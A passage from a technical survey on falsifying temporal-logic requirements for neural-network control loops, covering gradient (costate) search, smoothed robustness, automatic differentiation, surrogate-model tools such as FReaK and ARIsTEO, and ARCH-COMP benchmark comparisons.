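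The costate at t = 1 is 0.316 − 0.5 = −0.184. With A = −1, its equation is dλ/dt = λ, so

λ(t) = −0.184 exp(t − 1)

and the input change is δw(t) = +0.184 exp(t − 1). It grows from 0.068 at the start to 0.184 at the end. With a step size of 2.5, the new input is 0.5 + 0.46 exp(t − 1), which rises from 0.67 to 0.96 and stays within its limits. The state now reaches x(1) = 0.515. The robustness is −0.015, and the new input is a counterexample.

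The shape of δw(t) depends on the network. Without the network, the plant would have A = +1 and the costate would be −0.184 exp(1 − t), which is largest in magnitude at the start. The plant alone amplifies early pushes, so a tester who differentiated only the plant would put most of the change at the beginning. The network damps early pushes, so in the closed loop the change has the most effect at the end.

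This loop doesn't really need a gradient, since any constant input above 0.791 violates the requirement and random sampling would soon hit one.

### The complete search

The gradient holds only for small changes around one run, so the algorithm repeats the calculation. It needs an initial step size h and a constant c greater than 1:

1. Simulate the current starting state and input, and compute the robustness, t∗ and r∗.
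2. If the robustness is negative, stop and return the counterexample.
3. If the robustness is the lowest so far, store the run and multiply h by c. Linearize the loop at sampled moments up to t∗ and compute new changes δx(0) and δw(t). Otherwise, divide h by c and keep the old changes.
4. Add h δx(0) to the starting state and h δw(t) to the input. Clip every value that falls outside its permitted range to the nearest limit.
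5. Return to step 1, unless a stopping rule applies.

The printed algorithm does not make clear whether a retry after a failed step starts from the best run or from the failed one. The version in *Local Descent* returns to the best run and retries a limited number of times, with a smaller step each time.

Clipping matters when h is large. In the example, a step size of 5 would require an input of up to 1.42. The algorithm holds the input at 1 from about t = 0.39 onward, and the state still reaches 0.618.

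Yaghoubi and Fainekos list three possible stopping rules: a maximum number of iterations, a minimum change in robustness, and a minimum change in the starting state and input. Since the local search can end in a local minimum, they embed it in a global search, which explores the permitted inputs by uniform random sampling or simulated annealing. The local search begins after the global search has failed to improve on its best result 50 times in a row with random sampling, or 30 times with simulated annealing.

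### Why the search can stall just short of a violation

The costate starts its backward pass at x(t∗) − r∗, whose length is the remaining distance to the violating set. At a robustness of 0.001, the input change is therefore 184 times smaller than the one calculated above for a robustness of 0.184. The gradient vanishes at the boundary that the search has to cross.

In the one-state example, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 0.432h. With a fixed step size of 1, the robustness falls by 43% per step and is down to 0.0006 after ten steps. It never reaches zero with any fixed step size below 2.31. A growing step size can bring it below zero. With h = 1 at the start and c = 1.5, the robustness goes from 0.184 to 0.065, then 0.0018, then −0.0008.

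In a strongly nonlinear loop, a long step may raise the robustness, and the algorithm then shortens h again. Two of the three stopping rules also end the search when its changes become small, as they do near the boundary. This probably explains why the local search alone stalled at a robustness of 0.0002 to 0.0003 on the steam condenser. In Yaghoubi and Fainekos's other case study, a two-state system with a feedforward network, the local search did cross the boundary, but only by 0.00000077.

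*Local Descent* keeps the steps from shrinking as the run approaches the unsafe set by minimizing the plain distance instead of half its square. The gradient points in the same direction, but its length at t∗ is always one. A fixed step may overshoot the boundary, but this is acceptable because the aim is to violate the requirement. The tester can also place the target slightly inside the violating set. If the one-state search aims for 0.52 instead of 0.5, a fixed step size of 1 produces a violation on the fifth step.

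### Large networks and sharp corners

Because Simulink linearizes the model block by block, the work grows in proportion to the number of memoryless layers. Recurrent layers add more work because every stored value adds a row and a column to A. With the condenser's plant, a recurrent network with 1,000 stored values would give A about a million entries at every sampled moment, compared with 121 for the actual controller. Yaghoubi and Fainekos tried controllers with many more layers on both their case studies and observed a much smaller increase in total computing time than you would expect from this growth. They give no timings for these networks.

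The method also assumes that the network's activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied at each node, are smooth. Both case studies use an S-shaped function. Many modern networks instead use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Yaghoubi and Fainekos exclude such networks and suggest extending the method with techniques for switching systems.

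For ReLU this restriction may be stricter than necessary. According to the formula in *Local Descent*, when a system switches equations without a jump in its state, its sensitivity changes in proportion to the difference between the state's rates of change just before and just after the switch. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so in an otherwise smooth loop the two rates are equal and the sensitivity does not jump. Only A jumps, and the interpolation spreads that jump over the interval between two samples. A run that touches a corner without crossing it can still cause problems.

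The weakness of smooth functions is that they become nearly flat for large inputs. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent is 1 at zero but only 0.00018 at 5. If the controller's nodes operate in that range, almost no gradient passes through the network, and the result reflects little more than the plant's own response.

### From starting states to whole signals

The method grew out of work that at first varied only the starting state. *Linear Hybrid System Falsification Through Descent* (Abbas and Fainekos, 2011) covers systems that follow linear equations, which may differ between modes. For a single linear equation, shifting the state at t∗ by d requires shifting the starting state by exp(−A t∗) d. In the one-state example, the missing 0.184 at t = 1 requires a starting state of 0.184 · e = 0.5. Abbas and Fainekos applied the idea to an electrical transmission line with 81 state variables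 and found a violation by descending from the zero state.

Abbas and Fainekos (2013), in *Computing descent direction of MTL robustness for non-linear systems*, moved on to nonlinear systems, with requirements in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Abbas, Winn and colleagues (2014), in *Functional gradient descent method for Metric Temporal Logic specifications*, extended the search to starting states, system parameters and input signals together. For systems that switch between modes, Kuřátko and Ratschan (2014), in *Combined Global and Local Search for the Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, combined a global search with a local search that uses derivatives.

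Abbas and colleagues worked with sensitivity matrices, which run forward in time alongside the simulation. Let P(t) be the effect of the starting state on the state at time t, and Q(t) the effect of a constant input. Then

dP/dt = A P, with P(0) equal to the identity matrix

dQ/dt = A Q + B, with Q(0) = 0

If g is the direction at t∗ that leads away from the unsafe set, the starting state should change in the direction −P(t∗)ᵀ g and the input in the direction −Q(t∗)ᵀ g. In the one-state example, Q(1) = 0.632, so raising a constant input by 0.1 raises x(1) by 0.063.

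The forward method needs a separate Q for each segment of the input. For the condenser, which has 11 states and an input that may change at each of 3,500 steps, that means 38,500 numbers, compared with 11 for the costate. But the forward method also gives the sensitivities at every moment of the run, so a tester with several requirements on the same car can compute a descent direction for each from one simulation. The costate method needs a new backward calculation for each requirement.

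*Local Descent* extends sensitivity matrices to nonlinear systems with mode switches. Its main experiment uses a vehicle that has two off-center thrusters and moves on a plane. The search had to choose 24 numbers that would steer the vehicle past two obstacles to a goal within 10 seconds, and so falsify the claim that no input can do so. Simulated annealing alone succeeded in 4 of 150 searches with 100 simulations each. It succeeded in 16 when descent steps were added whenever the robustness fell below 2.5.

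The descent steps account for only part of this difference. The reported percentages imply that simulated annealing reached the threshold in 30 searches when it ran alone and in 41 when descent was available. Descent starts only below the threshold, so it cannot have caused that gap, which is probably due to chance. It is fairer to compare only the searches that reached the threshold, of which 13% succeeded without descent and 39% with it. Descent never began in 109 of the 150 combined searches, so much still depends on the global search.

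All of these methods require the system's equations. Yaghoubi and Fainekos moved to gray-box testing in 2017 by replacing the derivatives with successive linearizations along the run, still for inputs made of constant segments. In *Falsification of Temporal Logic Requirements Using Gradient Based Local Search in Space and Time* (2018), they let the search change both the segments' values and their switching times. In their later work on neural networks, they used the costate to eliminate the segments. Optimal control had already been used for falsification, and they cite earlier work by Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky on the air-fuel ratio of a gasoline engine.

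### Smoothing the robustness instead

Another approach keeps the whole requirement in the cost and rounds off the corners of the minimum and maximum. A common replacement for the minimum of a₁, …, aₙ is

−(1/k) ln(exp(−k a₁) + … + exp(−k aₙ))

The constant k sets the sharpness of the approximation. Suppose a car's speed peaks at 119.6 and again at 119.5, under a limit of 120. The margins are 0.4 and 0.5, so the true minimum is 0.4. With k = 10, the formula gives 0.37, and the gradient assigns 73% of its weight to the first peak and 27% to the second. With k = 100, the formula gives 0.40, but the first peak gets nearly all the weight. *Smooth Operator* (Pant, Abbas and Mangharam, 2017) constructs approximations of this kind that are infinitely differentiable and as precise as the user wants.

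The costate method needs only a small change to work with such a cost. The costate starts from zero at the end of the run and receives a contribution at every sampled moment, proportional to that moment's weight, instead of a single value at t∗. The search then pushes both speed peaks down at once. Its gradient also doesn't vanish at the boundary, because the smoothed robustness has a nonzero slope where it crosses zero.

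The smoothed value can have the wrong sign. With k = 10 and two margins of 0.05, it is −0.02 although the run satisfies the requirement. A falsifier that relied on this value would report a false counterexample, so it has to confirm every candidate with the exact rules. Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications* with a measure built on generalized means. They prove that the measure is sound and complete, meaning that its sign always agrees with the verdict. They also address locality and masking, in which a single moment or a single part of the formula determines the gradient and hides the rest.

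Yaghoubi and Fainekos considered smoothed robustness in 2018 but decided against it, because its accuracy depends on parameters such as k and no mature tool could compute it. The lack of tools is now less of a problem, since *GradSTL* (2025) makes STL available for training neural networks and STLCG++ (2025) computes differentiable STL values. Long time windows are another difficulty, because a smooth minimum over 2,000 nearly equal values gives each moment only about 1/2,000 of the weight. *SparseMax-dSTL* (October 2026) is meant to provide a sound measure whose gradient distribution does not depend on the window's length.

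Most of this work is on designing controllers and planning trajectories, where the aim is to raise the robustness. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) explains that gradient descent on a smooth measure works with any smooth nonlinear system, whereas the mixed-integer programs used before require linear or quadratic dynamics. The mathematics is the same for falsification, with the sign reversed. But smoothing the minimum and maximum does not create a slope where the signal itself is flat. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) cites one of the competition's gear requirements as a case where gradient guidance should be ineffective for this reason.

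### Differentiating the simulator

A tester with the simulator's source code can leave the whole calculation to automatic differentiation, the technique behind the training of neural networks. The software records every arithmetic operation of the simulation and applies the chain rule to them in reverse order. Suppose the simulator advances the loop in steps of length Δ:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δ f(xₖ, wₖ)

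The reverse calculation is then

λₖ = λₖ₊₁ + Δ (∂f/∂x)ᵀ λₖ₊₁

which is the costate equation in small steps. It uses the derivative at every step of the simulation, so there is nothing to interpolate. It also computes the product of the matrix and λ directly and never has to store A, which removes the difficulty with large recurrent networks. The price is white-box access, because the software has to read every operation, including those inside the network.

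*Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Automatic Differentiation* (Bennani, 2020) applied the technique to programs that combine continuous equations with discrete switches, such as a heater controlled by a relay. Differentiable simulators, which supply the gradients of states with respect to actions, have since become common in robot learning research. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) combines them with temporal logic to train controllers rather than to find their failures.

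Long runs cause numerical problems for every method in this family. If each step multiplies a small deviation by 0.9, a thousand steps shrink it by a factor of about 10⁴⁶, and the early part of the input receives practically no gradient. If each step multiplies it by 1.1, a thousand steps enlarge it by a factor of about 10⁴¹, and the gradient is too large to be useful. *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2024) reduces such problems in controller training by reusing commands from an earlier version of the controller at some time steps, which lets gradients pass through tasks thousands of steps long. This method does not apply directly to falsification, because the controller is fixed and the tester wants the test to include its reaction at every step.

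When testers have neither linearizations nor source code, they can learn the missing equations from recorded runs, as Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) do in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*. They train a neural network to reproduce how the system's state changes, using the costate calculation with the network's weights in place of the input. They then convert the trained network into explicit formulas and use these to solve an optimal control problem for the input with the lowest robustness. Because the formulas are approximate, they run each candidate input on the original system. If it doesn't violate the requirement, they add it to the training data.

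## Does gray-box search find failures that black-box search misses?

Yaghoubi and Fainekos tried the costate method on two control loops with neural-network controllers, but compared it with black-box search on only one, a steam condenser. There, random sampling and simulated annealing found no violation in any run, but both found one in every run once gradient descent was added. A black-box tool has since found a violation of the same requirement in the yearly falsification competition, so the condenser no longer shows that a tester needs gradients.

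### A feedforward controller

The loop without a comparison is a small nonlinear system with two plant states, x₁ and x₂. A decaying oscillation disturbs x₁, and x₂ acts on x₁ through sin(x₂). The external input w and the output of a five-layer feedforward network act directly only on x₂. The starting state is fixed at x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = 5, so the tester can vary only w, between −0.1 and 0.1. The requirement is

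G((x₁ < 0 and F[0,ε] x₁ > 0) → F[0,7] G(x₁ < 0.1))

The requirement is that whenever x₁ rises through zero, it must settle below 0.1 within 7 seconds and stay there. Starting from w = 0, the local search found an input that violates this requirement, with a robustness of −7.7 × 10⁻⁷.

Even a serious failure to settle would score close to zero, because the formula limits how negative the robustness score can get. When a run breaks a rule of the form "if A then B", the score falls below zero by the smaller of two margins: how clearly A holds and how clearly B fails. Here A is "x₁ is negative now and positive within ε seconds", which can hold only by a small margin. If x₁ rises at a rate of 1 per second and ε is 0.001 seconds, the margin of A is at most 0.0005, so the score can't fall below −0.0005 even if x₁ later climbs to 10. Yaghoubi and Fainekos describe ε only as a small positive constant,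 so we can't tell from the score how badly x₁ failed to settle. The score is also small enough to be a numerical error of the simulation. A rerun with a tighter solver tolerance could rule that out.

The example shows that the method works with a feedforward network, but not whether black-box search would have found the same failure.

### The steam condenser

A steam condenser cools steam back into water. The model follows the energy balance and the mass of the cooling water. The tester may vary the steam flow rate within 0.25% of 4, and the recurrent controller must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of the run.

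Yaghoubi and Fainekos first ran the local search alone from three constant inputs:

| Constant flow at the start | Robustness at the start | Robustness after local search |
|---|---|---|
| 3.99 | 0.241 | 0.00034 |
| 4.00 | 0.206 | 0.00030 |
| 4.01 | 0.171 | 0.00023 |

When the flow is constant, the margin varies by only 0.07 across the flow's whole permitted range, so a violation almost certainly requires a flow that varies over time. The local search found time-varying flows that reduced the margin by more than 99.8% in all three cases, but none caused a violation.

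They then compared four searches: random sampling and simulated annealing, each with and without gradient descent. They ran each search 50 times on an ordinary desktop computer, stopping a run when it found a counterexample or reached 60 seconds. The last row of the table shows the time divided by the number of simulations.

| | Random sampling | Simulated annealing | Random sampling + descent | Simulated annealing + descent |
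|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a counterexample | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Average lowest robustness | 0.0843 | 0.0503 | −0.0018 | −0.0016 |
| Average time | over 60 s | over 60 s | 15.8 s | 13.1 s |
| Average number of simulations | 600 | 600 | 87.5 | 62.3 |
| Time per simulation | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 0.18 s | 0.21 s |

Descent roughly doubles the time per simulation, because the search also has to linearize the model and run the costate equation backward. Assuming a plain simulation takes 0.10 seconds, this extra work took about 7 seconds of an average run in each of the two combined searches. Both still finished in about a quarter of the time that the black-box searches spent without finding a failure.

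The descent phase was short. The search starts descending only after 50 or 30 failed attempts in a row, so on average at most about 37 and 32 simulations, respectively, came after the first descent step. Roughly half of all simulations came before it. Starting earlier might have avoided some of those, but the three constant inputs show that descent from a poor starting point can stall.

The gap is far too large to be chance. Random sampling succeeded in none of its 50 runs, so its true success rate within a minute is very likely below 6%, while the combined searches succeeded in all 50 of theirs, so their rate is very likely above 94%. Yaghoubi and Fainekos used the same random seed for all experiments, but the 50 runs of one method cannot have been identical, since their average would then be a whole number. The seed probably gave each method the same series of random starting points. If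 so, random sampling with and without descent began from the same samples and differed only in the steps that followed.

### What the comparison leaves open

One benchmark isn't enough to tell how often gradients help. On the two-thruster vehicle, gradient descent tripled the success rate among searches that came close to a violation, a useful gain but much smaller than the jump from 0 to 50 on the condenser.

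The networks are also small, and Yaghoubi and Fainekos give no falsification rates for the larger ones they tried. They compared their method with two of the simplest black-box methods, but not with CMA-ES, Bayesian optimization or a search on a fitted model. They chose the condenser and its requirement, and developers naturally choose problems that suit their method.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because descent both adds a gradient and lets the search adjust the flow at every moment. In the *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019), the simulated annealing that accompanies descent on the condenser uses a flow made of 12 constant pieces, whose lengths may differ. If the original experiment used a similar format, the black-box searches could not produce the smoothly varying signals that descent could, and part of the gap might come from this difference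 rather than from the gradient. Restricting descent to the same 12 pieces would separate the two effects.

### The condenser in the competition

The condenser became a competition benchmark in 2019, and the S-TaLiRo team entered the gradient method on it. Yaghoubi and Fainekos had used S-TaLiRo for their experiments. The rules then allowed each tool 50 trials per requirement and up to 300 simulations per trial. Simulated annealing with descent succeeded in all 50 trials, with a mean of 62.26 simulations and a median of 55.

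This isn't an independent confirmation. Yaghoubi was on the S-TaLiRo team, and the mean matches the original experiment to two decimal places, so the team either submitted the original runs or repeated them with the same seed. S-TaLiRo used descent only for the condenser, and only when participants could choose the form of the input. It used a black-box optimizer for all other benchmarks.

The limits are now ten trials and 1,500 simulations per trial. Teams run their tools on their own computers and submit the inputs they find, which the organizers check. Where teams may choose the form of the input, they must be able to justify their choice from the problem, without prior knowledge of the solution. Teams may skip benchmarks, so many results are missing.

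The black-box tool FReaK found a violation of the condenser requirement in all ten trials, using a mean of 45.1 simulations and a median of 29 (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, 2025). FReaK fits a linear model to recorded simulations and searches that model for the next input to try. It needed somewhat fewer simulations than the gradient method, without access to the condenser's internals. These counts exclude the time FReaK spends fitting and searching its model and the time the gradient method spends on linearization, so they don't show which is faster.

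The other black-box tools did badly. Six other methods reported results on the condenser in 2025, and none found a violation in ten trials:

- ARIsTEO, which also searches a fitted model
- ATheNA
- FalCAuN, which learns a finite-state model of the system
- ForeSee
- the Bayesian optimizer ConBO-LS
- Part-X, which had up to 2,000 simulations per trial

The comparison with ForeSee and ConBO-LS partly answers the objection that the baselines were weak. Both are much more sophisticated than random sampling, and both had more simulations per trial than the original baselines. ConBO-LS also didn't have to divide its budget among requirements, because the condenser has only one.

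ATheNA's failure is the most interesting, because its users had looked inside the model. They reverse-engineered each benchmark and wrote a score for it by hand. For the condenser, they rewarded large swings in the steam flow between seconds 29.5 and 35. This score had a weight of 40%, and robustness had a weight of 60%. Either the score rewarded the wrong kind of signal, or knowing roughly what kind to look for isn't enough. A gradient gives much more detailed guidance, since it specifies how much to raise or lower the flow at each moment.

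Khandait and colleagues report that no tool found a violation of the condenser requirement in 2026, when FReaK did not enter. In 2025, no tool reported one under the prescribed format of 20 constant segments. FReaK's successes came under the free format. The form of the signal may therefore matter a great deal, but it can't fully explain those successes, because ConBO-LS used smooth interpolation under the free format and found no violation.

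### The other neural-network benchmarks

The competition has three requirements for the levitating magnet. The standard one, NN, requires the magnet to settle after each new command. A second version raises the parameter β from 0.03 to 0.04, which widens the tolerance from 0.065 to 0.085 for a command of 2 and so makes violations rarer and harder to find. In the third, NNx, the command may vary only between 1.95 and 2.05. The magnet must rise above 3.2 within the first second, come back to within 0.25 of position 2, and stay within 0.175 of it from second 2 to second 3.

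The table shows the number of successful trials out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in those successful trials in parentheses. All trials used the free format. SC is the condenser. LLM-Falsifier, developed by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, uses a language model to generate each input. It did not take part in the competition, and its developers limited it to 100 simulations per run instead of 1,500 to reduce costs.

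| Tool | SC | NN | NN, β = 0.04 | NNx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, 2025 and 2026 | not run | 10 (38.6) | not run | not run |
| ARIsTEO, 2025 | 0 | 4 (49.8) | 0 | 0 |
| ARIsTEO, 2026 | 0 | 3 (25.0) | 0 | 0 |
| ATheNA, 2025 | 0 | 10 (321.9) | 0 | 0 |
| ATheNA, 2026 | 0 | 10 (198.3) | 0 | 0 |
| ForeSee, 2025 | 0 | 10 (115.1) | 8 (237.5) | 0 |
| ForeSee, 2026 | 0 | 10 (72.9) | 9 (326.1) | 0 |
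| ConBO-LS, 2025 and 2026 | 0 | 10 (366.9) | 0 | 0 |
| FReaK, 2025 | 10 (45.1) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (30.9) | 10 (192.3) |
| LLM-Falsifier, up to 100 simulations | 0 | 1 (97.0) | 0 | 10 (1.0) |

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list random sampling with zero successes on SC, NNx and the version with β = 0.04. But Khandait and colleagues state that, for 2025, nobody had run it on these three under the free format, so the zeros reflect missing runs and don't show that random sampling fails.

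The means count only successful trials, so they understate how many simulations tools that often fail need. In 2025, ForeSee needed 237.5 simulations on average in its eight successes with β = 0.04. If its two failed trials each used their full 1,500 simulations, it needed about 610 simulations per counterexample, compared with FReaK's 30.9. Small differences between tools are also weak evidence, because ForeSee's mean on NN fell by more than a third between 2025 and 2026 even though the benchmarks did not change.

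NN is too easy to be a good test of a search method. Random sampling needs 38.6 simulations on average, fewer than ATheNA, ForeSee or ConBO-LS. In 2019, a tool called falsify succeeded on it in a single simulation in all 50 trials. Ernst and colleagues describe falsify as gray-box because it observes the outputs while a simulation is still running and learns from them, but it has no access to the model's internals.

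LLM-Falsifier's small budget of 100 simulations does not explain its low score on NN. Random sampling needs 38.6 simulations on average to find a failure on NN, so it would succeed within 100 about 93% of the time, while LLM-Falsifier succeeded in only one run out of ten. The budget could matter more on the condenser, although half of FReaK's successful trials took 29 simulations or fewer.

The input format also has a large effect on the results for the magnet. When the command must consist of exactly three constant segments, random sampling needs 277 simulations on NN, about seven times as many as with a free signal. This is probably because each jump in the command gives the magnet another chance to settle too slowly. A three-segment command has only two jumps, while a free signal can jump every 3 seconds, or about a dozen times.

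On NNx, the prescribed input format makes the problem easier. Only the first 3 seconds matter for this requirement, and the first segment lasts more than 13 seconds, so the search is over a single number between 1.95 and 2.05. Random sampling succeeded in eight of ten trials, which suggests about 0.1% of the permitted commands cause a violation. LLM-Falsifier found a violation on its first attempt in all ten runs. Both results would make sense if the violations lie at one end of the range, because a constant command at the limit is an obvious first guess, but random sampling rarely draws a value that close to it. In that case gradient descent would probably also succeed quickly, because clipping would set the input exactly to the limit.

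### The missing like-for-like test

None of the tools in the 2025 and 2026 competitions uses gradients of the system under test. Several fit their own model and search that, and CRLFal, new in 2026, trains a neural network to choose the inputs, but all of them treat the benchmark as a black box. The successor to S-TaLiRo, whose team includes Fainekos, entered only black-box optimizers. The recent results therefore don't compare gradient search with black-box search under the same conditions. The comparison between FReaK and the costate method uses results from different years, with different budgets and input formats.

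The 2020 competition came closer to such a test. S-TaLiRo's results from 2019 still counted, and a new tool, zlscheck, computed gradients of the robustness by automatic differentiation (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report*, 2020). To make this possible, its developers rewrote all the competition's models by hand in Zélus, a programming language for systems that change over time. They replaced Simulink's integrators with a simple fixed-step calculation, which made the rewritten models behave slightly differently from the originals, so they reran every counterexample on the original Simulink model and discarded any that were not counterexamples there. Linearizing the Simulink model directly, as Yaghoubi and Fainekos did, avoids both the rewriting and the mismatch.

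A fair test would run the costate method and FReaK on the same computer, with the same permitted signals and a limit on time instead of number of simulations. The magnet with β = 0.04 would be a good benchmark because five of the six tools with results on it failed in at least one trial and, unlike the condenser, it wasn't chosen by the developers of the gradient method. But its requirement contains a nested "eventually", which the costate method handles less reliably.

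## What can replace gradients when none are available?

The costate method needs a simulator that can linearize the model, and automatic differentiation needs the simulator's source code. A tester may have neither, for example when a supplier delivers the controller as a sealed program, or when every test runs on a physical test bench. For requirements on gears, even full access doesn't help, because the gradient of the robustness is zero. Testers have tried four substitutes: a model fitted to recorded runs, the activity of the network's neurons, an engineer's knowledge of the system, and what a language model has learned about the meaning of words like "throttle".

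### Fitting a model and checking it against the original

A surrogate model is a cheap imitation of the system, fitted to recorded runs. ARIsTEO, a tool for models that take hours to simulate, searches the surrogate and uses the original only to check the result. Khandait and colleagues describe its loop:

1. Run the original once and record its input and output.
2. Fit a surrogate to the recorded data.
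3. Search the surrogate with an ordinary black-box optimizer for an input that violates the requirement.
4. Run that input on the original. If it violates the requirement there too, stop.
5. Otherwise, use the new run to improve the surrogate and return to step 3.

Step 4 catches spurious counterexamples, which are inputs that violate the requirement on the surrogate but not on the original. Suppose the surrogate predicts that a throttle signal takes the car to 121 within 20 seconds, but the original reaches only 118. The signal is not a counterexample to AT1, but the next fit uses the run to correct the surrogate in the region where it predicted a failure. The surrogate can therefore be crude at first and remain inaccurate outside such regions.

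Checking each counterexample on the original system ensures that every reported one is genuine, but the search can still miss failures. If the surrogate predicts a large safety margin for an input that actually fails, nothing prompts the search to test that input on the original system.

In the competition, ARIsTEO used a very simple surrogate. It predicts the next output y from the last two outputs and two earlier values of the input u:

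y(t) = a₁ y(t−1) + a₂ y(t−2) + b₁ u(t−2) + b₂ u(t−3)

With one input and one output, there are only four numbers to fit. These were enough to find violations of AFC27, a requirement that limits the error in an engine's air-fuel ratio after sharp throttle changes. ARIsTEO found a violation in all ten trials, using 5.9 simulations on average, while random sampling found none. The competition's validator rejected some of the violating inputs, but only because rounding in the exported file had moved the throttle onto a forbidden limit.

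The same surrogate did badly on the car, probably because a linear formula can't represent gear changes well. In 2026, when participants could choose the form of the input, ARIsTEO found no violation of AT6b or AT6c, although random sampling found violations of both in every trial. A poor surrogate can be worse than none, because the search uses its simulations on inputs that violate the requirement only on the surrogate.

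### A linear model with extra variables

FReaK also fits a linear model, but adds variables so that the model can describe some nonlinear behavior. The idea comes from Koopman operator theory. Take a system with two states:

x₁(k+1) = 0.9 x₁(k)

x₂(k+1) = 0.5 x₂(k) + 0.3 x₁(k)²

The square makes the second equation nonlinear. Treating s = x₁² as a third variable makes the system linear, with s(k+1) = 0.81 s(k) as the third equation. FReaK doesn't have access to the system's equations, so it estimates the coefficients of such a linear model from simulations.

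A solver can search a linear surrogate model much more thoroughly than a nonlinear one. *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) computes the surrogate's reachable set, which contains all the states it can reach under the permitted inputs. It combines this set with the STL requirement in a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver returns the surrogate's least robust trajectory, and the paper's tool, FReaK, runs the original system from the same starting state with the same input. If the run violates the requirement, it is a counterexample. Otherwise, FReaK uses it as additional data for fitting the next surrogate.

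The whole-number variables represent choices in the requirement. A run violates "the speed always stays below 120" if its speed exceeds 120 at even one moment, and the program can select that moment using a 0-or-1 variable for each sampled moment. When the solver finishes, it has found the best answer for the surrogate, whereas simulated annealing or CMA-ES can stop at a local minimum.

This approach worked very well in the 2025 competition, where FReaK was the best tool on 20 of 21 requirements when the input signal could be chosen freely, according to the comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues. FReaK found a violation of AT1 after 4.8 simulations on average. On AT54, which concerns fourth gear, it needed 2.4, whereas random sampling succeeded in three of ten trials, after 932 simulations on average.

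The solver is also the method's bottleneck. Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*, point out that such programs can get exponentially harder to solve as the number of 0-or-1 variables grows. Twenty variables allow about a million combinations. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but long time windows and nested operators add many more variables.

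The linear model also has limits. Kötz and colleagues note that some nonlinear systems cannot be made exactly linear by adding a finite number of variables. For x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.1 x(k)², adding a variable for x² requires variables for x³ and x⁴, which require still higher powers, without end. A linear model is also hard to fit to systems that can settle at several points or that oscillate in a repeating cycle.

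### From a trained network to a formula

Kötz and colleagues therefore fit a nonlinear model, a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. On the levitating magnet, their method, FalConN, works as follows:

1. Run the original once with a command that jumps at random to one of its two limits every 5 seconds.
2. Train a small network, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 nodes, so that the simulated magnet follows the recorded runs.
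3. Convert the network into a formula. An evolutionary search combines arithmetic operations, exponentials, sines and cosines into candidates that match the network's output.
4. Solve an optimal-control problem for the input that gives the formula the lowest robustness.
5. Run that input on the original. If it isn't a counterexample, add the run to the data and train the network again from scratch.

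Step 3 loses some accuracy, but it gives the solver exact derivatives that are quick to compute. Small errors accumulate over a run, so the formula that best matches the network's output at single moments isn't always the best choice. In one example, a formula with a complexity score of 23 reproduced the recorded runs better than one with a score of 30 that matched the momentary values more closely. Kötz and colleagues choose the formula by its error over whole runs.

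Step 4 doesn't simulate the formula from start to finish. It treats the input and the state at every time step as unknowns and requires neighboring states to fit together:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (h/2) (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)

Here h is the step length and f is the rate of change the formula predicts. For the standard magnet requirement, h is 0.2 seconds, so a 40-second run has 200 steps. The solver adjusts the input and all the states together until the steps fit and the robustness is as low as the solver can make it.

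The solver uses a smoothed robustness, computed with the same logarithmic formula as in other gradient methods and a sharpness k of 2. At this sharpness, the smoothed minimum of two equal margins is 0.35 too low. The magnet's tolerance is only 0.065 for a command of 2, so a predicted violation can be an artifact of the smoothing even if the formula for the magnet is exact. The run on the original also reveals this error.

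FalConN was allowed at most ten runs of the original per trial. It found a violation of the standard requirement in all ten trials, after 3.0 runs on average. It also found a violation of the version with a wider tolerance in all ten trials, after an average of 2.4 runs, compared with 30.9 for FReaK. For the requirement that covers only the first 3 seconds, it found a violation in six trials.

The comparison with FReaK is unfair, though, because the competition requires at least 3 seconds between jumps in the magnet's commanded position. The optimal-control problem, as Kötz and colleagues describe it, has no such rule and lets the command change every 0.2 seconds. Their counterexamples do change the command rapidly, which gives the magnet no time to settle and makes the two settling requirements much easier to violate.

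FalConN's most common problem was the solver, which often stopped without finding a solution. Some of the inputs it stopped at still violated the requirement on the original. Kötz and colleagues didn't count these as successes, although a tester who only wants a counterexample would accept them. The method can't yet handle systems that switch between modes, such as a car with gears. The published comparison counts runs of the original, not the time spent on training and optimization.

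### Watching the network's neurons

All of these methods treat the network as part of an unknown system. A tester who can record the network's neuron outputs during a simulation can also use them to guide testing, even without weights or derivatives. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) partly motivated this approach. It tried four existing falsification methods on control systems with neural networks, found that they failed on several of the systems, and called for tests that take the network into account.

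Coverage is the usual replacement for gradients. In ordinary software testing, coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests have executed. For a neural network, it can measure how many neurons the tests have activated, where a neuron is active if its output exceeds a threshold. But a controller acts over time, and a neuron that is briefly active may have a different effect from one that stays active for several seconds. *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems* therefore considers whether a neuron becomes active during the run, whether it stays active for a given duration, and how its activation changes over time.

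For example, a neuron's output might be 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3 at four successive moments. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron is active for two moments in a row, so it is not covered if coverage requires three. If the third kind of behavior requires a change of at least 0.4 between two successive moments, the changes from 0.2 to 0.7 and from 0.8 to 0.3 both count.

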